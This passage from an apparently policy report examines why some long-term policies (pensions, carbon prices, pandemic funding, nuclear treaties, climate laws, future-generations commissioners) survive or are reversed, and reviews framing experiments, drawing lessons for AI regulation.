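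Matto Mildenberger, Erick Lachapelle, Kathryn Harrison and Isabelle Stadelmann-Steffen tested whether rebates changed Canadians' support for carbon pricing. For their 2022 study, they interviewed the same people up to five times between February 2019 and May 2020, before and after the first rebates. Support in Ontario ended within two percentage points of where it began. In Saskatchewan it rose by five points, but only to 32 per cent (summarised in the 2035 Initiative's *Rebate schemes haven't fixed the politics of carbon pricing*).

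Soon after the rebate arrived, only 55 per cent of respondents in Ontario and 75 per cent in Saskatchewan correctly said they had received one. Those in Saskatchewan guessed an average of C$268, when the true average was C$444.

Ignorance was only part of the problem, because party loyalty also shaped how people understood their rebates. Mildenberger and colleagues showed half of 605 respondents in the two provinces a mock tax return with their own rebate on it. This did not raise support for the charge, and it made people more likely to think they paid more than they got back, even though most got back more. The effect was concentrated among Conservative voters.

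Switzerland has paid similar rebates since 2008, as a discount on health insurance bills. In a 2019 survey of 1,050 residents, 85 per cent did not know that the discount existed. Telling people about it modestly raised support for the existing scheme, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but did not increase support for a higher tax. In June 2021 Swiss voters narrowly rejected a climate law that would have raised both the tax and the rebates.

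These experiments measured the effect of information, not of the payments, and the Canadian interviews ended while the charge was still low. Better delivery might have changed the result. Smart Prosperity Institute (2022) noted that Ottawa already planned to make the payments more visible. From July 2022 the government paid them every three months, usually straight into bank accounts, and in 2024 it gave them a clearer name, but support did not recover. By then the charge had reached C$80 a tonne, inflation had made people angry about prices, and the Conservatives were campaigning to "axe the tax". The government had also weakened its case in 2023 by exempting home heating oil, which mostly helped one region.

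Mark Carney, who succeeded Justin Trudeau as Liberal prime minister, cut Canada's consumer carbon charge to zero from 1 April 2025. The cabinet could do this by regulation, without a vote in Parliament. The Liberals won that month's election after removing their opponents' best-known issue.

Both countries kept or rebuilt carbon limits for industry. Canada still prices emissions from large industrial sites, and since 2023 Australia has required its largest emitters to meet limits that tighten each year or buy credits. These policies also raise costs, but voters don't see those costs on a fuel receipt. The visibility of the cost seems to have mattered more than its size, though opponents of the industrial rules also get less public sympathy.

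### Pandemic preparedness after COVID-19

Congress did not fund pandemic prevention on the scale the White House proposed, even after a shock as large as COVID-19, which should have made prevention popular. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending $65.3 billion over seven to ten years on vaccines, tests, surveillance and protective equipment, about one-seventieth of the $4.65 trillion that Congress provided for pandemic relief. Legislators drafting a large social spending bill that autumn cut the preparedness money to a small fraction of the request, and the version that became law in August 2022 contained none. The administration asked for $88.2 billion over five years in its next budget and did not get it either. In December 2022 Congress reorganised the responsible agencies but provided no funding on that scale.

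Later decisions went further in the same direction. In March 2025 the US health department moved to cancel about $11.4 billion in pandemic-era grants to state and local health services, and some states fought the cuts in court. In August it ended 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. Manufacturers had developed mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 faster than any other type. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026.

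International funding for pandemic preparedness also fell short. In 2022 the World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated that poorer countries needed another $10.5 billion a year in outside help. Governments set up a Pandemic Fund that year, and by 2025 donors had pledged it roughly $3 billion in total, less than a third of one year's estimated need.

Pandemic preparedness money had no protected source, so it had to compete with other spending every year and would end if no one acted to renew it. No party won an election by promising less preparedness, the way Abbott had won by promising to end the carbon price. The companies and health departments that would have received the money were too few or too weak to defend it. The pandemic also created opponents of preparedness as well as supporters, because arguments over lockdowns and vaccines had made public health agencies a partisan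 issue. Much of the opposition was about the pandemic itself.

### The 1963 nuclear test ban

Nuclear arms control is the closest parallel here to AI, because it tried to restrain a dangerous technology that rival states were competing to develop. Public pressure also played an unusually large part in the 1963 test ban. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). In 1954 fallout from an American test reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of its crew died. Scientists later found radioactive material in American wheat and milk.

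Researchers in St. Louis collected children's baby teeth to measure strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear tests. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* reports that the average child born there in 1963 had 50 times more of it in their teeth than one born in 1950. A member of the research team presented the results to the Senate. Parents could therefore see the harm as something happening to their own children, years before anyone could count the resulting cancers.

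Public support for a nuclear test ban was not consistent. In July 1961, as a crisis built over Berlin, Americans favoured testing by two to one, according to a Gallup poll cited in the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Two years later, a week before the final talks opened in Moscow, Harris (1963), in *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows*, found wide but wary support for a ban. The two polls asked different questions, and the Cuban missile crisis came between them. The Democratic National Committee reprinted the Harris article, which suggests that the party saw the issue as an asset.

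Negotiators had disagreed about inspections for years. American officials believed that distant instruments could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so they wanted to inspect suspicious sites. They first asked for about 20 visits a year, and by 1963 President John F. Kennedy would have accepted five or six. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three and feared that inspectors would discover how weak his arsenal was. The two sides finally left underground tests out of the treaty. It then needed no inspectors, because each country could detect explosions in the air, in space and under water with its own equipment.

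The same exemption won over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose opposition could have blocked the treaty in the Senate. The Chiefs accepted it on conditions that included continued underground testing and better monitoring. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The ban has no expiry date and remains in force in 2026. France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980.

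The treaty dealt with fallout far better than with the arms race. Burr and Montford credit it with a significant success for public health but note that it made underground testing routine. An essay in The New York Review of Books called it a bonanza for the military, which went on to perfect new missile systems underground. The public had demanded an end to the contamination, and once it stopped, pressure for further limits weakened.

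*The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989) compared more than 500 surveys with the government's decisions on four arms control initiatives between 1945 and 1980 to estimate how much public support arms control needs. Support below 50 per cent rarely influenced officials. Support of 60 to 69 per cent succeeded even against powerful bureaucracies, and support of 70 to 79 per cent also deterred political opponents from attacking the decision. The test ban, with 73 per cent support, fits this pattern.

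A later treaty, a complete ban on nuclear tests, opened for signature in 1996. A year later, 70 per cent of Americans wanted the Senate to approve it and 13 per cent did not, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Poll Shows Support for Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Remains Strong*. In 1999 the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48. A coalition that favoured the treaty had commissioned the poll, which may have inflated the reported support. The more important difference from the earlier treaty is probably that the issue was less salient. Graham found that people knew twice as much about nuclear weapons as about the agreements to limit them, and by the 1990s there was no fallout to remind them of the subject.

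### New START and the end of nuclear limits

New START, which the American and Russian presidents signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspectors could arrive at short notice and count the warheads on a missile, which no earlier treaty had allowed. These inspections gave the American military its own reason to support the treaty. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) reports that the general in charge of US nuclear forces told Congress that the United States would have no insight into what Russia was doing without the treaty.

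Treaties need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so the Obama administration had to win over Republicans to ratify New START. Jon Kyl, their leader on the issue, demanded money to modernise the American nuclear arsenal. The administration offered an $85 billion plan, averaging $8.5 billion a year. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, though Kyl voted against it. The weapons budget has since grown to $20 billion a year, but the treaty limits it was meant to secure are no longer in force.

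Both countries met the limits by the 2018 deadline. Verification failed first, when the two governments paused inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed them. After the United States backed Ukraine against Russia's invasion, Russia suspended inspections and data exchanges in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. In January 2025 the US State Department judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024 but had not done so on a large scale.

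New START was due to last ten years, with one possible extension of five. The US and Russian presidents agreed to that extension in February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep the limits informally for another year. According to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, Donald Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied. The treaty ended on 5 February 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, this is the first time since 1972 that no treaty has capped US and Russian strategic weapons.

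American officials had come to see the two-country treaty as inadequate because China was catching up, and they wanted a broader agreement that would include China's arsenal and Russia's short-range weapons. China refuses to join until the United States and Russia have made deeper cuts. It has a little over 600 warheads, almost three times as many as in 2020, and has never accepted a limit on them, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

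No replacement was in sight by late 2026. On 28 September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). The leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their declaration promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but sets no limits, inspections or dates (Xinhua 2026, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*). One analyst thought that China had avoided committing itself to three-way negotiations (quoted in Cole 2026, *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit*).

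Voters played little part in ending New START. Democrats in Congress introduced resolutions urging the president to negotiate, but keeping the limits required a new agreement between hostile governments. A domestic law stays in force until someone repeals it, and so does the 1963 test ban unless a member withdraws. New START had an expiry date, so its limits would lapse if any later dispute prevented a new agreement.

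### What the surviving policies have in common

The table sets the eight cases side by side.

| Policy | Who paid, and how visibly | When benefits came | Main opponents | Compensation | Obstacle to reversal | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian pensions, 1997 | Workers and employers, on every payslip | From about 2015 | Opposition MPs, two provinces | Exemption for existing pensioners | Consent of two-thirds of provinces | In force |
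| US Social Security, 1983 | Workers and future pensioners, partly visible | At once for solvency, decades for the rest | Public employees' unions, pensioners' groups | Long notice | Pensions depend on the money | Mostly in force |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Chemical firms, barely visible to voters | Decades | Chemical firms at first | Money and extra time for poorer countries | Trade limits, investment in substitutes | In force and broader |
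| Australian carbon price, 2012 | Large emitters, visible in power bills | Decades | Main opposition party, industry | Tax cuts, higher pensions | A vote in Parliament | Ended in 2014 |
| Canadian consumer carbon charge, 2019 | Households, visible at the pump | Decades | Conservatives, several provinces | Rebates | Almost none | Ended in 2025 |
| US pandemic preparedness, 2021 plan | Taxpayers, barely visible | In the next pandemic | Few open opponents | None | None, as funding needed new votes | Mostly unfunded |
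| Nuclear test ban, 1963 | Military and weapons laboratories | Within a few years | Joint Chiefs, some scientists and senators | Underground tests | No expiry date | In force |
| New START, 2010 | Military | At once | Republican senators | Money for weapons | None after 2026 | Expired |

Eight cases cannot support firm conclusions. Most were chosen because they are famous, and once we know which policies survived, it is easy to find features that seem to explain why. Several causes also acted at once. Canada's carbon charge, for instance, might have survived without high inflation and an unpopular prime minister. Some cases are also hard to classify. New START ran its full term and both sides met its limits, so it could count as a success even though it was not renewed.

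The length of the wait for benefits does not distinguish the policies that lasted from those that didn't. The ozone treaty will take most of a century to achieve its full effect, and Canadian contributors waited almost two decades, yet both policies lasted. New START brought immediate benefits but lapsed. If voters' impatience were the main threat to durability, we would expect the opposite pattern.

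Policies with visible costs are at greater risk of reversal, but some last. Both carbon prices that households noticed ended within about six years, while the industrial versions survived. Yet Canadian workers accepted a larger and equally visible deduction for their pensions. They expected to receive the benefits themselves, from a fund whose managers were independent of the government. This fits the petrol-tax experiment, in which Americans were more willing to pay when the money went into a trust fund. The carbon rebates show that compensation alone protects a policy less well, since people may not notice it, may not believe that it covers their costs, or may expect to keep it after the policy ends.

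All four policies that lasted began with support from both sides of politics, or from governments of different parties. The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously and the test ban by a wide margin, and a bipartisan commission prepared the way for the 1983 pension law. In Australia and Canada, the main opposition party campaigned for repeal from the start. Broad agreement may partly be a sign that a policy was easy to accept, rather than the reason it lasted. It was also not enough to preserve New START, which 13 Republican senators had supported.

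The policies that lasted also gave powerful groups a reason to oppose reversal. Chemical companies had invested in substitutes, pensioners depended on the contributions, and Canadian provinces held a veto. Preparedness had no such defenders. Millions of people benefited from Canada's carbon charge, but most did not know it. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 was intended to provide some of this protection through legally binding targets and an independent adviser.

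Finally, the policies that lasted continued by default. Pension contributions, the ozone limits and the test ban stay in force unless someone acts, and Canada's pension rules penalise ministers who fail to agree. Preparedness funding and New START needed a fresh decision to continue and did not get one. The carbon prices also continued by default, but each scheduled increase gave opponents a new occasion to attack them. A default mainly protects a policy from neglect, and it does little more than delay repeal when a party can win an election by promising it.

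## Institutions built to protect long-term policy

Some governments have tried to make long-term policies harder to repeal by building institutions that shield decisions from elections or bring the interests of future people into decision-making. Few of these institutions have faced a government determined to undo their work, so it is less clear how effective they are than their reputations suggest.

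### Independent central banks

Central banks were the model for many later institutions designed to protect long-term policy. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a problem they called time inconsistency. A government promises low inflation, and workers and firms agree on wages on that basis. Once wages are fixed, the government can create some extra jobs by letting prices rise faster than it promised. Workers learn to expect this and demand higher wages from the start, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no extra jobs. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed handing monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does.

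Campos, Ginefra and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to climate policy in *Institutions and Climate Change*, a review of research from several disciplines. A government gains by announcing an ambitious target and gains again by dropping it when the costs arrive. Firms that expect the government to drop the target invest too little in clean technology, which makes the target harder to meet.

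In the early 1990s Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. The economist Adam Posen doubted that independence was the cause. He argued that a central bank can hold out against politicians only while an influential part of society wants low inflation, and that such countries would have had low inflation anyway. Turkey illustrates what happens without that support. Turkish law made price stability the central bank's main goal, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who wanted low interest rates, dismissed three governors between 2019 and 2021. Inflation passed 85 per cent in October 2022.

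There is better evidence from Britain that the institution itself matters. When the government let the Bank of England set interest rates in May 1997, the long-term inflation rate implied by bond prices fell almost at once. Public attitudes could not have changed that quickly, though investors may have been reacting to what the decision revealed about a new government.

Campos and colleagues call the parallel between central banking and climate policy imperfect, because a central bank steers a single variable and soon learns whether it is succeeding. Voters can use the same evidence to judge the bank. An agency that guards against a rare catastrophe cannot build a similar track record. In Jacobs and Matthews's spending experiments, putting unelected officials in charge did little to reassure people.

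### The UK Climate Change Act

The Climate Change Act of 2008 applied part of this model to emissions. It set a legally binding target for 2050, at first a cut of 80 per cent from 1990 levels and since 2019 net zero, which means removing as much greenhouse gas as the country emits. The government must also set a carbon budget, a cap on total emissions, for each five-year period about 12 years before it begins. Ministers therefore choose limits that their successors will have to meet. The Climate Change Committee, a panel of independent experts, recommends each budget and reports on progress every year. Unlike a central bank, it has no power to decide policy, and Ward, writing for the London School of Economics, corrects the common claim that it does.

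The Act has constrained ministers to some extent. In 2022 and 2024 the High Court found the government's plans for meeting its carbon budgets unlawful, and ministers had to write new ones. Britain met its first three budgets, and its emissions have fallen to about half their 1990 level. But the recession that began in 2008 and the decline of coal, which had started long before the Act, both helped. Campos and colleagues cite an international estimate that climate legislation lowers emissions by 0.78 per cent in the short run and 1.79 per cent in the long run, while reaching net zero would take cuts of roughly 7 per cent a year. They also report that Ireland and Finland copied the British law with disappointing results, partly because their monitoring and enforcement arrangements differed.

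Party competition led to the Act. After David Cameron became Conservative leader in 2005, he hugged a husky in the Arctic to improve his party's image, according to the Oxford Smith School's *Conservative's plan to scrap net zero target* (2025). He backed Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law and proposed an independent body to audit emissions. Labour, then in government, did not want to be the only major party opposing such a law, so it introduced one, and only a handful of MPs voted against it.

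That agreement ended on 2 October 2025, when the Conservatives promised to repeal the Act if they won the next election. Their briefing, *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025), argues that the Act forces ministers into policies that raise bills and drive industry abroad while global emissions keep rising. Someone who doesn't favour the present over the future could accept this argument, because it is about who pays and whether the policy works. Theresa May, the former Conservative prime minister who had strengthened the Act's target, called the pledge a "catastrophic mistake" that upended 17 years of consensus, according to Carbon Brief's *Badenoch backlash*.

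The pledge has not changed the law so far. The Conservatives are in opposition, and the next general election is not due until August 2029. But they are no longer alone in opposing the Act's aims. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026) describes Reform UK, which campaigns against net zero, as a major force in British politics.

### Commissioners and committees for future generations

A second group of institutions leaves decisions with politicians but appoints someone to represent people who cannot vote yet. The table compares the four best-known examples.

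| Body | Main powers | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finland, Committee for the Future (1993) | 17 members of parliament study long-term issues and reply to a government report on the future each term | Permanent since 2000 |
| Israel, Commissioner for Future Generations (2001) | Demand information, and time to prepare an opinion on a bill | Post vacant from 2006, abolished in 2010 |
| Hungary, Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations (2008) | Investigate complaints, intervene in court cases, call for a halt to environmental damage | Since 2012 a deputy within the general ombudsman's office |
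| Wales, Future Generations Commissioner (2016) | Advise and review public bodies, which must follow recommendations or justify not doing so | In place, current term to 2030 |

The two bodies that could most easily obstruct bills or projects lost their independence or disappeared. Israel's commissioner, the retired judge Shlomo Shoham, could slow a bill by asking for time to examine it. Members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, complained about the cost and interference, and never appointed a successor. Hungary's commissioner, Sándor Fülöp, took up hundreds of citizens' complaints and challenged individual building projects. A government with a two-thirds majority then wrote a new constitution that merged several ombudsmen into one office, and Fülöp's successors have had to act through the head of that office. The merger may not have been a reaction to his work, since it covered other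 ombudsmen too.

Finland's Committee for the Future has lasted longest of these institutions. It poses little threat to anyone because it seldom handles bills, cannot block anything, and is made up of politicians whom voters can remove. It has made governments report regularly on the long term, but it is hard to identify a costly policy that exists because of it.

The most thorough evaluation of such an institution comes from Wales. The Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies to pursue seven goals and to weigh long-term needs when they make decisions. *Fit for the Future?* (March 2026), an inquiry by the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, found "pockets of good practice" but little change across the system. Most of the nearly 350 citizens who took part knew little about the law. Nobody had used it successfully to challenge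 a public body's decision in court. Several witnesses doubted that anyone could prove which decisions the law had caused.

One witness told the committee that the commissioner has about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion, or roughly £1 for every £19,000 spent. The Welsh Government appoints and funds the commissioner, whose job includes criticising that government. The committee recommended considering whether the parliament should take over both tasks and whether the commissioner should be able to start legal challenges. Other witnesses, including health and local government bodies, feared that tougher enforcement would replace cooperation with box-ticking.

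The best-known test of the law is the cancellation of a motorway. In 2019 the Welsh first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled a relief road for the M4 around Newport, which the commissioner of the time had opposed. Admirers of the law often credit it with the decision. But Drakeford cited cost as well as the environment (Mansfield, 2026, *Campaigners condemn Labour’s U-turn over M4 relief road*), and a tight budget alone might have led him to cancel the road. His party, Labour, had also passed the 2015 law. In October 2026, now in opposition, Labour called for work on a new road to begin (Groves, 2026, *Welsh Labour criticised over calls for M4 relief road after axing plans*).

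The Plaid Cymru government has ruled out the old route but has begun an 18-month study of road improvements (Nation.Cymru, *Third Menai crossing plans revived as ministers announce study*, 2026). The present commissioner, Derek Walker, urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards" (Price, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*, 2026). Walker can issue public warnings, such as Future Generations Cymru's *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*, but he cannot stop the road from being built.

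### A resource game played across generations

Laboratory games can isolate the effect of a voting rule, which national histories can't. Hauser, Rand and colleagues, in *Cooperating with the future* (2014), put people into groups of five, each representing a generation. The first generation received a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. If the group took 50 units or fewer, the pool refilled for the next generation. If it took more, every later generation got nothing. After each generation there was an 80 per cent chance that another would follow. A group gained nothing from restraint, because the benefit went to strangers who could never repay it.

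When each person decided alone, 68 per cent took a fair share of 10 units or fewer, but the resource still collapsed. Of 18 games that reached a second generation, four still had a pool at that point, two had one in the third generation, and none did in the fourth.

In another 20 games, each person voted on how much everyone should take, and all five received the median vote. Every pool survived in every generation, and the share of people proposing 10 units or fewer rose to 88 per cent. Hauser and colleagues argue that voting helped because it let a majority restrain the greedy and reassured people who were willing to hold back only if others did.

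Without a vote, if defectors take the full 20 units and everyone else takes 10, all five group members must cooperate to save the pool, whereas three cooperators are enough with a vote.

| Share of people who cooperate | Chance that all five do | Chance that at least three do |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 15% | 81% |
| 88% | 53% | 99% |

The rule alone raises the chance of saving the pool in one generation from 15 to 81 per cent. The extra cooperation adds much less, but it is essential over many generations. With an 81 per cent chance in each generation, only about 4 per cent of pools would survive 15 generations, compared with about 80 per cent with the extra cooperation. Hauser and colleagues got a similar figure, 84 per cent, when they simulated 15 generations from their participants' real decisions.

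To preserve the pool, the vote also had to bind everyone. In a third version, three members voted and were bound by the result, while the other two took what they liked. In the simulation, 1.5 per cent of those pools survived. Hauser and colleagues compare this to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that left many emitters unbound. A national law on AI has the same weakness if developers abroad can ignore it.

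Voting still worked fairly well when the researchers made restraint less attractive. Lowering the chance of a next generation by 10 percentage points reduced a pool's chance of survival by 4.6 points, while lowering the amount a group could safely take by 10 units reduced it by 14.6 points. The size of the sacrifice therefore mattered more than doubt about whether anyone would benefit, much as a large tax rise mattered more than delay in the Finnish survey experiment.

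The game shows that a selfish minority can ruin a resource that most people want to preserve, and that majority rule can prevent this. But it leaves out most of what makes politics difficult. Players voted on one question without any campaigning, knew exactly how much they could safely take, and all bore the same cost. Hauser and colleagues also compared 128 countries and found that more democratic ones had more sustainable energy policies, even after adjusting for income and corruption. Democracies differ from other countries in too many ways for this comparison to show that democracy caused the difference.

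### Future Design and citizens' assemblies

Researchers in Japan working under the name Future Design have tried to change what people want when they deliberate. In a laboratory game led by Yoshio Kamijo and Tatsuyoshi Saijo, groups of three chose between a larger payment and one a quarter smaller. Taking the larger payment reduced what every later group could earn. Of the ordinary groups, 28 per cent chose the smaller payment, compared with 60 per cent of groups in which one member was assigned to speak for future generations.

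In 2015 the town of Yahaba, in northern Japan, brought residents together in four groups to discuss its long-term plans, and asked two of the groups to imagine that they lived there in 2060. The present-day groups concentrated on current problems, while the imagined future residents favoured slower and more difficult projects. When the groups then met to agree a joint list, more than half of the chosen proposals came from the groups speaking for 2060. Residents also accepted a small cost, backing a 6 per cent rise in water charges to pay for long-term upkeep.

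Four groups in one town are a very small sample, and the participants knew what the exercise was meant to achieve. People who accept the role of a future resident may play it without changing their own views. A town meeting also has no organised opponents. Researchers have not yet shown that the effect lasts until the next election, or that it spreads to neighbours who did not take part.

Citizens' assemblies, in which a random sample of the public hears from experts, deliberates and makes recommendations, also depend on elected politicians to act. What politicians did afterwards mostly explains why assemblies in Ireland and France had different results. In Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens, 80 per cent of members said in 2017 that they would pay higher taxes on carbon-intensive activities. A cross-party parliamentary committee took up much of the assembly's work, and in 2020 Ireland legislated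 for a carbon tax that rises every year until 2030. France's climate convention of 150 citizens avoided proposing a carbon tax, which had set off the "yellow vest" protests in 2018. It made 149 proposals in 2020, and President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on nearly all of them unfiltered. The resulting law weakened many of them, and members of the convention gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

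### Electoral systems and bargains with industry

Ordinary political institutions may matter more than any of these purpose-built ones. Finnegan found strict climate policies in countries with proportional elections and routine bargaining with industry, and electoral security helps explain them. A party that loses 2 per cent of the vote loses about 2 per cent of the seats under proportional representation, but under the British or American system it can lose every marginal constituency and its majority. Politicians who are less afraid of losing office can impose costs on consumers, and regular bargaining lets them compensate the industries that would otherwise fight the policy. Finnegan argues that each institution strengthens the effect of the other.

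Countries with these institutions also differ in other ways, such as trust in government, so a comparison of this kind cannot prove causation. A later study by Finnegan and others, which Campos and colleagues review, gives stronger evidence of causation because the oil shocks of the 1970s hit all rich countries at about the same time, when their electoral systems were already in place. Countries with proportional representation and strong welfare states kept their high fuel taxes, while countries with majoritarian elections let theirs fall by 20 to 40 per cent in real terms over the next decade. The fall may not have required any vote, because inflation erodes a tax fixed in pence per litre unless politicians raise it. Proportional representation and strong welfare states did not protect fuel taxes where trade unions opposed them.

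Renewable energy subsidies follow the same pattern. According to Campos and colleagues, Germany kept subsidies that cost consumers about €7 billion a year, while press criticism and a revolt by government MPs led Britain to cut subsidies that cost roughly £1 billion. In 2012, Germany's upper house, which represents the states, blocked the government's attempt to reduce payments for renewable power. Several of those states had many jobs in the industry.

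Institutions that protect a policy can also protect its opponents. German unions and coal regions used their access to government to obtain about €40 billion and a closing date for coal plants as late as 2038. Britain closed its coal plants much faster, partly because its coal industry had no comparable access. Whether AI companies or safety rules became established first would therefore matter a good deal.

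### The objection that majorities should stay free

Many supporters of democracy distrust these institutions. A majority today has no better claim to rule than a majority in 2050, so it seems wrong for one to bind the other. Thomas Jefferson made this argument to James Madison in 1789, writing that the earth belongs to the living and that every law should expire after 19 years. The dispute continues in climate politics. *Introduction* (Tobin, Paterson and VanDeveer, 2025), the opening chapter of a book on climate governance, describes a tension between those who want stable policy and those who want to reopen it to political conflict.

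Madison replied that the living also inherit improvements made by the dead, and may owe something in return. A modern version of that reply is that irreversible harm, such as the destruction of a fishery or a stable climate, binds later generations far more tightly than a law, which they can repeal. In practice, the institutions described here bind very little. The British Parliament can abolish the Climate Change Act by a simple majority, and any minister can ignore the Welsh commissioner by explaining why.

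The objection is harder to answer when it concerns who speaks for the future. People in 2060 cannot correct a commissioner who misjudges what they want. Newport's future residents, for example, might have preferred the road. Opponents can reasonably suspect that the commissioner is presenting personal politics as the interests of future generations, and no election will settle whether they are right.

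The objection is strong against a rule that stops later voters from changing a policy, especially where knowledge is changing quickly. Campos and colleagues describe a trade-off between credibility and the ability to adapt. The European Union has managed this trade-off by keeping its long-term targets while revising the instruments used to meet them, and 81 per cent of the climate measures it has adopted since 1992 remain in force. The objection is much weaker against a rule that makes governments publish their reasons or wait before taking an irreversible step. Later majorities could still repeal a law that prevented an AI catastrophe, but a catastrophe might leave no majority able to decide anything.

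### Institutions or the consensus behind them

The Climate Change Act lasted 17 years without a serious threat of repeal, but this is weak evidence that its design protected it from repeal. The main parties agreed with its aims throughout, and a law with that support survives whether or not it is well designed.

In 2011 Australia's Labor government and the Greens could not agree whether to cut emissions by 5 or 25 per cent, so they created a Climate Change Authority, a weaker version of the British committee, to recommend a figure. The main opposition party took no part. By the time the authority proposed a 15 per cent cut, Tony Abbott's government was dismantling the carbon price. The authority survived because Abbott lacked the Senate votes to abolish it, but it had no policy left to protect. Denmark's first climate law, in 2014, also lacked broad opposition support, and it contained no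 numerical targets for emissions. After eight of ten parties reached an agreement in 2019, a new law set binding targets and gave the advisory council a stronger role.

These comparisons suggest that consensus protects long-term policy more than institutions do, though institutions also matter. Fuel taxes held up after the oil shocks in some countries but not in others under similar pressure, and Germany's upper house stopped cuts that the government wanted. In both cases the institution helped people who already had a stake in the policy, such as workers in renewable energy, but it could not have created that group. Campos and colleagues reach a similar view, that institutions can make a policy harder to reverse but cannot stop a government determined to reverse it.

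Britain's Climate Change Act makes climate policy only modestly harder to reverse. While it was in force, ministers still cut renewable subsidies, and when the Conservatives and Liberal Democrats in the coalition government disagreed over a carbon budget in 2013, their leaders settled the matter privately. A future government could repeal the Act with one ordinary bill, and by convention the House of Lords would not block it if the winning party had promised repeal in its manifesto. Cancelling the long-term contracts that guarantee many wind farms a price for their electricity would be much harder, because the owners could sue.

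## Experiments on how the case for future-oriented policy is put

Institutions protect long-term policy mainly where the public and the main parties already agree with its aims. Supporters of AI rules therefore need to know whether good arguments can create that agreement. Researchers test arguments with framing experiments, in which randomly assigned groups read different cases for the same policy, or no case at all, and answer the same questions. Most of the large experiments concern climate change, where campaigners have tried appeals to personal legacy, duty to future generations, more immediate benefits and fear of loss.

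### Legacy and duty to future generations

Early results were encouraging. In *How will I be remembered?* (2015), Zaval, Markowitz and Weber prompted some participants to think about their legacy. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Focusing on Lasting Legacy Prompts Environmental Action*, these participants wrote a short essay on how they wanted future generations to remember them. They gave more to an environmental charity than the others and believed more firmly in climate change. *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, by Hurlstone, Price and colleagues, found that legacy messages also made people favour the present less in a game with real stakes.

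Larger tests have found smaller effects. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 messages and exercises among more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised support for climate policy the most, but only by 2.6 per cent, according to Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024). A text presenting climate change as a threat here and now raised belief in climate change by 2.3 per cent. None of the 11 made people do more of a tedious task that paid for tree planting, and several made them do less.

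Letter writing also did best among five approaches that Syropoulos and colleagues tested on more than 3,000 people. ICPSR's *Protect future generations, a more effective approach to environmental messaging* reports that conservatives and independents broadly accepted a responsibility to future generations, although they tend to resist messages about personal responsibility for climate change. Messages about future generations might therefore help build support across parties.

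Reading a letter seems to do less than writing one. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, gave American parents two descriptions of life in 2050, one with strong climate policy and one without. Some parents read them as a factual report, some as letters from a stranger in 2050, and some as letters written by an AI system in the voice of their own child, using the child's name, age and home town. Both kinds of letter increased empathy for future generations. Neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or on whether parents gave away a 50-cent bonus, and the letters in their own child's voice did no better than those from a stranger.

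The analysis covered the 1,654 parents who had read both futures, and fewer people finished the letters than the report. Those who read the letters were therefore relatively committed, but the letters still did not change their policy views. An experiment of this size could have missed an effect as small as the one in the 63-country study. The letters also made the good future seem less likely. The petrol-tax experiments suggest that people support long-term policies more when they are confident the policies will deliver. If so, a moving description of disaster could reduce support for the measure meant to prevent it.

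Campaigners report larger gains. In a test across 23 countries, a message about protecting future generations raised the share of people who strongly supported government action on climate change by an average of 11 percentage points, according to the Climate Advocacy Lab's *Later Is Too Late*. A message about making polluters pay raised it by 7 points. These figures count people who moved from "support" to "strongly support", a shift that most academic studies would record as a small change in the average. The comparison group read nothing, so part of the gain may come from having just thought about climate change.

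### Side benefits and losses

If people care more about the present, stressing a long-term policy's immediate benefits might win it more support. Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath tested this in 2016 in two experiments with 1,675 people in total. They justified cuts in greenhouse gases by pointing to new jobs and technology, stronger communities or better health instead of a lower risk from climate change. None of these justifications reliably increased support. People who like clean air may already favour climate policy, and opponents may not believe the promised jobs will come.

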